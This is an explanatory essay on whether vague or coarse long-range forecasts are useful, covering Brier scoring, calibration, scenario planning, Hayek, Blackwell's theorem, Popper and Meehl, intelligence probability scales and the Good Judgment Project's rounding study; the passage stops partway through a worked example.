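# Is a vague forecast still useful? Imprecise long-range forecasts, scenario planning and the judgement of probabilities

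## What makes a forecast imprecise, and how forecasts are scored

The most exact forecasts name an event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 70% chance that the sitting president wins the next election. Many forecasts about the distant future give none of these precisely. An analyst might write that a crisis will probably ease, or that some technology will be in wide use within a generation. Such statements may help people judge how likely events of that kind are, or they may fit so many outcomes that nobody could test them or act on them.

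The problem is worse for longer-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts for ten or more years ahead, but forecasters had often worded them too loosely for anyone to say whether they came true. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, had the same difficulty. Most of the forecasts behind its grants were imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant decision are often nearly impossible to state exactly or would take too much effort to specify. As a result, many of these forecasts can't be judged right or wrong.

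Vague forecasts can also affect decisions that put lives at risk. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe an example from before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan had about a 30% chance of working, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

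### Four ways to be imprecise

Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, quote a prediction about Iran from the 2006 forecast by Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis: "The Iranian nuclear program crisis likely will result in Tehran eventually backing down." This prediction is hard to score.

The forecast doesn't define the event precisely. If Iran and its opponents signed a settlement, reasonable people could argue that Iran had backed down, that its opponents had, or that they had found terms that let everyone claim a win, and the forecast's wording doesn't settle which is right.

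The probability in a forecast can also be imprecise. Lehner and colleagues cite earlier research in which different people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. Two people reading that Iran is "likely" to give in could therefore disagree about whether it probably will.

The word "eventually" also sets no deadline. The sentence comes from an annual forecast, so the deadline may have been the end of 2006, but we can't be sure. A probability without a period means very little, because an event is more likely to happen at least once in a long period than in a short one. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the difference. If an event has a chance f of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1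 − f)^T. At 1% a year, that comes to 63.4% over a century. Two people who agree completely about the risk of nuclear war could therefore seem to be more than sixty points apart if one means the next year, the other means the next century, and neither says so.

The Stratfor sentence is at least clearly about one country. Other forecasts leave open whether the writer means one particular event or any event of a certain kind (an event class). For example, "more countries will get the bomb" could be about Iran or about any country, and anyone setting policy towards Iran would want to know which. Tetlock and colleagues kept the two apart in the questions they put to forecasters in 1997. They asked how likely each of a list of named countries was to declare itself a nuclear power. They also asked how likely it was that one or more nuclear weapons would be used in combat, by anyone against anyone.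 The second question is clear even though it covers a very wide range of possible wars.

### Coarse and vague

An imprecise forecast can be coarse or vague. A coarse forecast uses wide but clear categories, so anyone can tell later whether it came true, and this breadth may not be a fault. A vague forecast is faulty because it leaves unclear what would have to happen for it to come true, by when, or how likely that is.

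The clairvoyance test, which Tetlock and colleagues apply to their own questions, helps distinguish clear questions from vague ones. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without first asking what it meant. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists who study how to check forecasts, gives "cold, normal, or warm conditions" as an example of a forecast in categories. This forecast passes once the forecaster has fixed the temperatures that divide the three categories. A forecast of "nice" weather fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "nice" means.

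A forecast can include exact dates and still be too vague to score. In one of Muehlhauser's examples, forecasters in 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score this prediction, because the forecasters never said how accurate "reliable" was. Another forecast from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The 20-year range is acceptable, but the vague description of the event is a problem, because the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

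Words in a forecast don't have to be vague if writer and reader share a definition of them. Under the standards that the US Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, "even chance" means a probability between 45% and 55%, so an analyst who uses the phrase gives a fairly narrow range. "High confidence" is vaguer because, as Friedman and colleagues point out, there is no reliable way to know whether an analyst who writes it means something nearer 70% or 90%.

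Vagueness also comes in degrees. Muehlhauser accepts that people can score even a loosely worded forecast if every reasonable reading of it gives the same verdict. Otherwise, the forecaster can tighten the wording in advance. For example, it was unclear whether India counted as a nuclear power in 1988, because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had not declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Tetlock and colleagues settled such cases by counting a country only if it had made an official declaration and carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. This rule makes the question answerable, but narrower than the one most people care about, which is which countries have nuclear weapons.

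Some professional forecasters strongly defend imprecision. Forecasters told Lehner and colleagues that demands for clarity stop them from expressing what they mean. For example, "backing down" conveys compactly that a government will accept something worse than it wanted, which a list of treaty terms would not. Many also prefer words to numbers because they think numbers suggest a precision that isn't there. Their objection to describing events more precisely is a strong one, but their objection to numbers is weaker, since an unsure forecaster can give a range such as "60 to 80%" without implying false precision.

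Vague wording also makes it harder for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Lehner and colleagues expect them to misremember what they meant, so that "fair chance" becomes a low probability if the event doesn't happen and a high one if it does.

### Scoring

To score a forecast, write down 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and compare that with the stated probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau's Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared gap

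(f − x)²

where f is the forecast and x is the outcome. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better.

A single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecaster may have judged badly or been unlucky. Researchers therefore average scores over many forecasts.

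Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, where lower is better. Without the squaring, the expected scores would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

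An average Brier score combines several things that are worth separating. The base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable cases. If it rained on 30 of the last 100 days, the base rate of rain is 30%. Choosing the comparable cases takes judgement and can change the base rate substantially. Tetlock and colleagues note that anyone can lower the base rate of new nuclear powers by counting every country in the world. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the list does not help a forecaster assess Pakistan.

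Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that do not.

A forecaster can have either calibration or resolution without the other. Take 100 days, 30 of them wet, and three imaginary forecasters. Anna says 30% every day. Her calibration is perfect, but her resolution is zero because she never distinguishes one day from another. Her average score is 0.21. Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. He is also perfectly calibrated, but because he has sorted the days, his score improves to 0.15. Carl sorts the days exactly as Ben does but swaps the two probabilities, saying 10% where Ben says 60% and vice versa. His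 score is much worse, at 0.40. Yet his resolution is as good as Ben's, and anyone who noticed the pattern could make his forecasts useful by swapping the probabilities back.

The average score splits exactly along these lines:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty here is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, which for the rain is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No forecaster can change it. Ben's resolution of 0.06 is subtracted from it, giving his score of 0.15. Carl has the same resolution, but a calibration error of 0.25 is added to his score.

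Brier scores are therefore not comparable across different sets of questions. Where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster with no skill can say 1% every day and average about 0.01. A fairer comparison is with the score a forecaster would have got by stating the base rate for every one of the same questions. Even then, a good score does not prove that the forecast was useful to anyone, as with a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

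Published studies also report variants of the score. Brier (1950) set out the original for weather forecasters in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, and runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no event it is double the figure from the formula above, so Anna would get 0.42. Friedman and colleagues average over the two outcomes, which brings the scale back to 0 to 1. Lehner and colleagues report the gap without squaring it because it is easy to understand, and they do not claim that it rewards honesty.

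All of these scoring rules need a forecast probability, f, and an outcome, x. A coarse forecast defines the event clearly enough to determine x, and at worst gives a range for f. If a forecast is vague, somebody has to decide afterwards what the forecaster meant, and the score depends partly on that decision.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a description of events that could happen, with or without a probability attached. In *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, says that a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", whereas a scenario is one of several, sometimes many, pictures of the future. The panel's Fifth Assessment Report covered 900 alternative scenarios for limiting climate change, according to the IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking*.

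Scenario planning means preparing for several possible futures instead of a single predicted one. *The Futures Toolkit* (UK Government Office for Science, 2024) describes a common method. Planners list the forces that could change their field and pick out those that are both important and uncertain. They group these into two independent axes, cross the axes to get four possible worlds, and describe life in each. Then they ask how a policy would fare in all four. The Office did this for Britain in 2050, with social cohesion and trust in institutions on one axis and growth and technical progress on the other, so that officials could stress-test plans for cutting emissions to net zero.

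Scenario planners look for what would hold up in any of the four worlds, so they don't need to forecast which one is coming or rank them by likelihood. The office justifies this approach by arguing that most forecasting models extend past trends using a fixed view of how the system works, and become less reliable over long periods as the system changes.

The Brier score can't be applied to a scenario without a probability, because there is no forecast probability, f, to score. Usually there is no clear outcome, x, either, since the office expects that parts of different scenarios will come true but no single scenario will.

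Planners have long disagreed about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) reports that the first generation of scenario planners, at the oil company Shell and elsewhere, adamantly opposed doing so, and describes the debate as far from closed. Shell objected that probabilities presuppose a complete list of possible outcomes, which nobody can write for a distant future. A forecaster might reply that the list can always end with "none of the above", and that a planner who cannot put even a rough number on that entry also cannot say how likely it is that any of the listed scenarios will happen.

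## Why a coarse forecast can inform, and when a forecast says nothing

Like Shell's planners, the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that people can foresee some futures only in outline. He argued this about whole fields of science in several works, including a 1964 essay on complex phenomena and his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). In the lecture, he called forecasts "pattern predictions" if they describe the general character of an outcome without its particulars. He thought economists would often have to settle for these, but that they were still worth having.

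### Predicting the kind of outcome

Hayek's example is a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. Nobody can predict the winner scientifically, because that would require knowing the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment of play. But a spectator who knows the rules of several games will soon recognise this one, and can then predict which kinds of move the players will and won't make.

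He explained the difficulty with a distinction he took from Warren Weaver, formerly of the Rockefeller Foundation. In "unorganized complexity", averages are enough. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is. In "organized complexity", the outcome also depends on how the individual parts connect, so averages can't replace facts about each part. Market prices, for example, depend on what every buyer and seller happens to know. An economist can describe the conditions under which supply will match demand, but can't calculate the resulting prices.

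The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar obstacle in his own field in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), borrowing an idea from the chemist Irving Langmuir. In some systems, small differences cancel out, like the errors when someone measures a table many times. In others they grow, as when an unstable object leans slightly to the right instead of the left and sets off an avalanche that buries a village. A forecaster might know that the slope is dangerous and still be unable to predict the day of the avalanche.

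*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, adds that, besides missing facts, a forecaster may have an incomplete theory, from which even someone with all the data couldn't derive an exact prediction. A forecaster with both problems has to make an even coarser forecast.

Hayek argued that pattern predictions are informative about the world because they "can be falsified". He admitted that they were "a second best", but he preferred "true but imperfect knowledge" to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

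Hayek's own example from economics is less convincing than the ball game because its prediction is partly vague, not just coarse. He blamed unemployment on wages and prices that had drifted out of line with demand, and said his theory would be false if wages rose generally, the money supply stayed constant and unemployment did not follow. But he didn't specify how large the rise in wages had to be, how much unemployment would follow, or how soon. If unemployment stayed low for three years, a supporter could reply that it was still coming.

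### What a reader loses when a forecast is coarse

The mathematical case for coarse forecasts comes from the statistician David Blackwell, who worked out when one source of information is better than another whatever decision someone faces. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" to mean anything that produces a signal whose probability depends on the true state of the world, such as a medical test or a forecaster who sometimes issues a warning.

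*Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture on the economics teaching site QuantEcon, gives an example in which the world is in one of two equally likely states and a signal can be high, middle or low. The three signals appear 60%, 30% and 10% of the time in the first state, and 10%, 30% and 60% of the time in the second. A messenger passes on only "high" or "low", and tosses a coin whenever the signal was "middle", so the reader hears "high" 75% of the time in the first state and 25% in the second. The original "high" would have raised the probability of the first state from 50% to 86%, but the messenger's "high" raises it only to 75%.

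Anyone who receives the three-way signal can produce the messenger's version by tossing a coin, but nobody can recover the original from that version. Statisticians call the degraded version a garbling. Blackwell's theorem is that one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. One direction is easy to see, because whoever has the original signal can garble it and then do whatever the other person would have done. The converse is harder. Blackwell proved it in 1951 for cases with two possible states, which covers any yes-or-no event, and gave a more general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

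A forecaster who replaces exact probabilities with broad categories garbles them, which can never make the forecast more valuable to an ideal reader. This reader knows how often the forecaster issues each statement before each outcome, updates correctly, and chooses the best action. The forecast's value to her can't fall below zero either, because she can always ignore it.

The theorem compares a forecast only with degraded copies of itself, so a coarse forecast from one source can still be more useful than an exact forecast from another. A regional expert's two-word warning is not a garbling of an amateur's "37%", because the expert knows things the amateur doesn't, and many readers would do better with the expert's warning.

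### A worked example

Take an event class with a base rate of 10%, such as a coup in a certain kind of country within a year. A forecaster looks at each case and either writes "elevated risk" or writes nothing. She issues the warning before 60% of the cases in which the event happens and 20% of those in which it doesn't. In 1,000 cases the numbers come out like this:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Total | Chance of the event |
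|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elevated risk" | 60 | 180 | 240 | 25% |
| No warning | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the forecaster issues the warning before the event happens than before it fails to happen. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. To update, a reader multiplies the odds by it:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

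A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Silence is also informative, because the forecaster stays silent before 40% of events and 80% of non-events. That ratio of one half halves the original odds to 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%.

By itself, "elevated risk" is vague about probability, but a reader who knows the forecaster's record can treat it as a coarse forecast with two categories. The event is 25% likely after a warning and 5.3% likely without one. The forecaster warns before 60% of events, and it is a common mistake to conclude that the event is 60% likely after a warning. Three out of four warnings are false alarms, and a reader who counted only those might dismiss a forecaster who is somewhat useful.

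The improvement in accuracy is small. A forecaster who says 25% after a warning and 5.3% otherwise can expect a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.090 for stating the base rate every time.

The value to a decision-maker can be larger. Suppose the event would cost her 100, and she can protect herself fully for 15. She should do so whenever the probability is above 15%, her decision threshold, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss. Without a forecast the probability is always 10%, so she never pays for protection and expects to lose 10 per case. With the forecast, she pays 15 in the 24% of cases with a warning, which averages 3.6 per case. She still loses 100 in the 4% of cases where the event comes without a warning, which averages 4. Her expected cost falls from 10 to 7.6. Perfect forecasts would reduce it to 1.5.

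If protection costs 30, the same forecast is worth nothing to her. Even after a warning the probability is only 25%, below her threshold of 30%, so she never buys protection. If protection costs 4, the forecast is also worth nothing, because even without a warning the probability is above 4% and she always buys it. The forecast has value only for people whose protection costs between 5.3 and 25. It is worth most, 3.6 per case, to someone whose protection costs 10, because without the forecast she would be undecided.

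The same example can show what readers lose when a forecast is coarse. Suppose the forecaster privately sorts her warnings into "high" and "moderate". Her grade is "high" before 30% of events and 5% of non-events, and "moderate" before 30% of events and 15% of non-events. If she published the two grades separately, "high" would mean a 40% chance of the event and "moderate" an 18% chance. The reader whose protection costs 15 would act just as before, since both probabilities are above her threshold. The reader whose protection costs 30 could now buy it on "high" warnings alone, which would reduce her expected cost from 10 to 9.25.

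Merging two categories therefore harms a reader only if her threshold lies between them. A forecaster with one client can choose categories to suit that client, but one with thousands of readers doesn't know their thresholds, so she has good reason to publish the finest grades she can tell apart. How much harm rounding does in practice depends on forecasters' skill, which researchers have measured on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts.

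### Predictions that could hardly fail

The forecast in this example is informative only because the 60% and the 20% differ. If an analyst writes "tensions may rise" before 70% of crises and also before 70% of quiet periods, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the warning should not change a reader's beliefs. The analyst's record might still look impressive, because 70% of the crises came after a warning.

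Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, met something like this in Vienna in 1919. In *Science* (1957), a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, he recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it using his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that this new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

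Popper complained that no case could have counted against Adler's psychological theory. It could attribute feelings of inferiority both to a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and to a man who gives his life trying to save the child, because the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. It would have been refuted if astronomers had found them where everyone before Einstein would have expected.

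Popper concluded from this that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that someone who didn't hold the theory would have expected something else. He also thought that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. He accused astrologers of the "soothsayer's trick" of predicting "things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail". He did not think an untestable theory had to be worthless, and he expected that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed would one day find a place in a testable psychology, but he did not count their successes so far as evidence for their theories.

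Meehl made the same point with an imaginary theory of the weather. If he predicts that it will rain sometime next April, and it does, nobody will be impressed. If he predicts rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days and is right, people may take notice but will suspect luck. If he correctly names the 7 days, they will start to take him seriously, since there are about two million ways to choose 7 days from 30. If he also gets the inches of rain on each day roughly right, they will think his theory is a good one.

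Meehl noted that this is one of the rare points on which Popper and the followers of Bayes agree. Readers can quantify it with another likelihood ratio, which measures evidence about the forecaster instead of the event. They divide the chance that the prediction comes true if the forecaster knows something by the chance that it comes true anyway. The first chance can't be more than 100%, so if a prediction was 95% likely anyway, its success can multiply the odds that the forecaster knows something by at most about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). If it was 10% likely anyway, its success can multiply those odds by up to 10.

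A forecaster would need 45 independent successes on predictions that were 95% likely to match one success on a prediction that was 10% likely. Few people have made 45 checkable forecasts about the distant future, so a long-range forecaster who sticks to safe predictions will probably never show that she knows anything.

### Coarse forecasts can be risky

Popper and Meehl object to safe predictions, and a coarse prediction need not be safe, so their objection does not refute Hayek. Hayek would not have thought it did, since he published his 1964 essay in a volume honouring Popper and praised Popper's test in his Nobel lecture.

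A forecast made in 1980 that the Soviet Union would no longer exist in 1995 would have been very coarse, with no exact date or cause, but few people would have expected it to come true. An almanac that lists the minute of sunrise for every day of next year is extremely precise, but its success is no evidence of special insight. Meehl asked psychologists for numerical predictions where possible, even with rough tolerances. Where theories were too weak for that, he recommended predicting ranges, rank orders and the shapes of curves, which are all coarse predictions that can turn out wrong.

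A coarse forecast has less content than a precise one. "All planets move in circles" rules out more than "all planets move in ellipses", because every circle is an ellipse, so any observation that refutes the claim about ellipses also refutes the one about circles. The claim about circles is the better hypothesis to test by Popper's standard, and astronomers tested it and found it false. The claim about ellipses was less precise but much closer to the truth, and Hayek recommended giving up precision for truth in this way.

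People can measure how much content a coarse forecast has lost. Anyone can look up how often it rains on exactly 7 days in April and work out how much credit a forecaster deserves for predicting that. They can't do this for a forecast of an "unsettled" April until somebody defines "unsettled". If the forecaster defines it afterwards, she can choose a meaning that fits what happened. If she could have claimed success after any outcome, she was certain to succeed with or without insight, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

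Even a clear prediction may lend little support to a theory if rival theories imply it too. In 1974 Hayek warned that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. Unemployment did rise steeply in the United States and Britain when their governments brought inflation down in the early 1980s. But economists who rejected Hayek's theory also expected this, so the rise did little to show that he was right about the cause.

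Even a precise prediction can be excused when it fails. Meehl pointed out that scientists always test a theory together with assumptions about their instruments and about whether the experiment went as planned, and they can blame those assumptions for a failure. He still counted an exact success as support for the theory, and admitted that this looks like "heads I win, tails you lose". His reason was that if both the theory and the assumptions were wrong, it would be a strange coincidence for their errors to cancel and give the right number. This argument is weaker for a coarse prediction, because two errors are much more likely to cancel well enough to give a result somewhere in a wide range than to give one exact value.

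Blackwell's argument also has a gap, because it assumes a reader who already knows the forecaster's 60% and 20%. A real reader has to estimate them from past forecasts whose outcomes could be checked. In the worked example, it would take about 70 cases on average, seven of them with the event, before the record favoured an informative forecaster by 10 to 1 over one who issues warnings at random in 24% of cases. A forecaster who covers 70 countries can build that record in a year. Someone who makes a single forecast about the middle of the century can't, so readers have to judge that forecaster by other forecasts he or she has made, or by the record of people who use similar methods.

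This is why vagueness does more damage than coarseness. Readers can learn over time how much a coarse forecast is worth, even though it may be worth little. Vague forecasts don't build up a track record, so readers can't tell an excellent forecaster from a useless one. Researchers can recover only part of that record, by asking several people to put numbers on the text.

### Readers who are not ideal

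The guarantee that a forecast can't have negative value also depends on the reader knowing what probability the forecaster's words correspond to. Suppose the reader whose protection costs 30 has never seen the record and takes "elevated risk" to mean about 40%. She will buy protection after every warning, which costs her 7.2 on average. She will still lose an average of 4 to events that come without a warning, bringing her total to 11.2, compared with 10 if she had ignored the forecast.

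A reader might also misunderstand the forecast completely. Suppose protection costs her 15, and she mistakes warnings for reassurance, and reassurance for warnings, one time in three. An apparent warning then raises the true probability to only 13%, which is below her threshold. If she knows how often she misreads, she will ignore the forecast and be no worse off than without it. If she trusts her reading, her expected cost rises to about 10.9. The forecaster is as good as before, but unclear wording has turned a saving of 2.4 into a loss of 0.9.

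Readers also push forecasters towards too much precision. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster asked people to choose between two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The participants knew that the right answer was 159, which only the wide range contained, yet 90% of them thought the narrow one was better. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster explained such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but less informative, and people will accept some error to avoid a useless answer.

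The preference is reasonable for some purposes. The middle of the narrow range, 145, is 14 away from the true number, and the middle of the wide one, 175, is 16 away. Meehl would have given the near-miss some credit. His later paper *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) argued that a theory gets "money in the bank" from predictions, including near-misses, whose accuracy would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". But someone who relied on the narrow range's upper limit and put out 150 chairs for the delegations would have been nine short.

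Forecasters have a reason to give readers what they like. In a follow-up, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster noted that forecasters get credit for being informative immediately, but get credit for accuracy only after the outcome, if at all. With a long-range forecast, the forecaster may have retired by then.

Yaniv and Foster also asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. The typical participant would have had to widen their ranges about 17-fold to reach 95%. A reader who took such ranges literally would be far too confident that they contained the answers.

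The widths of the ranges were still informative. Participants tended to be further from the truth on questions where they gave wider ranges, and the correlation between width and size of error within each participant's answers averaged 0.76. When participants could choose their own level of detail, as if answering a friend, about 80% of their answers were within roughly one and a half widths of the truth. Someone who dated an event to a particular decade might well be a decade or two out, but was very unlikely to be wrong by a century. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people use width to signal how large an error to expect, rather than to set firm limits on where the truth lies. A reader who knows this can learn a good deal from a coarse estimate, even when the truth falls outside its range.

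Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from precision. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that consumers consider estimates in finer units more precise and have more confidence in them, even though converting "1 year" to "365 days" adds no information. This gives a careful forecaster a reason to round. In the essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, someone who guesses a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year may prefer to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely", because "12%" suggests accuracy to the nearest percent.

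The essay recommends giving the 12% anyway and stating separately how firm it is. This is better than rounding it to "pretty unlikely", because that phrase mixes the forecaster's estimate with her doubts about it, and the reader can't separate them. She can write instead that she puts the chance at 12% and that a day's research could easily move it to 5% or 25%.

Sometimes the forecaster has no estimate worth giving. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) describes experiments in which people could choose how coarse to make their answers. Those who knew little about a question often gave a more precise answer than their own confidence justified, because an answer wide enough to be safe would have been too wide to be useful. When they were allowed to say "don't know", they could avoid both kinds of answer. A forecaster whose client won't accept "don't know" is therefore likely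 to give a number that the forecaster doesn't believe.

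## Rounding off 888,328 geopolitical forecasts

The Bay of Pigs story is a standard warning against vague probabilities, and the original document was even vaguer than the story suggests. On 3 February 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Defense Secretary Robert McNamara their evaluation of the CIA's plan. In that document, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to the department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the chiefs attached the condition that Cubans give the landing force significant support within two days. They didn't say how likely that was, so a reader couldn't tell whether "a fair chance" already allowed for the support not coming.

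The 30% figure comes from Peter Wyden's 1979 history of the invasion. David Gray, the general who drafted the evaluation, was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures. A figure would have given Kennedy a clearer warning, but it would have applied to a landing near the port of Trinidad, which the chiefs had evaluated before the CIA moved it to the Bay of Pigs.

### Seven phrases for probability

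In 1964 the CIA's Sherman Kent criticised his colleagues for writing vaguely about probability, and divided them into "mathematicians", who were comfortable with numbers, and "poets", who were not. US intelligence agencies have since settled on a compromise, a scale of seven phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, divided its version of the scale into equal steps. The version in the Director of National Intelligence's 2015 standards has much narrower steps at the ends.

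| Phrase | Equal steps | 2015 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 0–14% | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 15–28% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 29–42% | 20–45% |
| Even chance | 43–56% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 57–71% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 72–85% | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 86–100% | 95–99% |

Official reports are often coarser than this. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which mean little more than that the analysts think something is probably true. The 2017 report on Russian interference in the US presidential election printed the seven-step scale, but its key judgements gave levels of confidence instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Strictly, confidence describes how good the evidence is, so anyone can be highly confident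 that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. But if a report gives no separate probability, readers will probably treat the confidence level as one.

Printing a scale doesn't guarantee that readers will follow it. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes research in which most people thought "a good chance" of being assaulted was more likely than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow. The choice of phrases and ranges also matters. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based scales on evidence of how people interpret the phrases. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC, the National Intelligence Council and British defence intelligence.

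### The Good Judgment Project

To measure how much accuracy is lost by using such scales, researchers needed many exact forecasts about events whose outcomes they knew. They got them from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams that competed in forecasting tournaments run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The project won every year. Its thousands of volunteers gave numerical probabilities for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

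The project also included experiments. The organisers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of online training that told them to use base rates, average several estimates, avoid common biases and imagine possible futures. Both teamwork and training improved accuracy. Each year the organisers put the best 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. If the superforecasters had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they generally stayed ahead.

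The project's combined forecasts were better still. Its algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then usually pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense if each forecaster knows something the others don't, because the average of their forecasts is more cautious than a forecast based on everything they know together.

When the volunteers could choose their own numbers, they made finer distinctions than the official scale allows. In the third and fourth years, the average forecaster used 30 different probabilities. It remained unclear whether the difference between, say, 60% and 65% contained any information.

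### What rounding cost

Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding off the forecasts and scoring them again. They included only yes-or-no questions and forecasters who had made at least 25 predictions in a year. That left 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions.

They first calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. Then they divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With two bins, which stood for phrases like "we judge", every forecast became 25% or 75%. Three bins stood for low, moderate and high confidence, and seven for the official phrases. Finally, they scored the rounded forecasts and calculated the percentage change on each question. If a group's score on a question went from 0.160 to 0.200, rounding had made it 25% worse. They averaged these changes over questions because forecasts on the same question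 were not independent.

Rounding made the average score worse for every group and on every scale:

| Forecasters | Score before rounding | 2015 scale | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
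| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were still informative after being rounded into two bins, even though their scores rose by an average of 562%. That figure is an average of percentage changes, and a percentage change can be enormous if the original score was close to zero. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but still a good score. The median change for superforecasters was 142%.

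Rounding to two bins still reduced accuracy. Someone who can say only 25% or 75% can't score better than 0.0625 on any question. The superforecasters had scored 0.032 or better on half of the questions, so rounding to two bins was certain to at least nearly double their scores on those.

A worked example shows how much information survives. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 90% chance. Her expected Brier score on these is

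0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.09

If she has to say 75% instead, it becomes

0.9 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.1125

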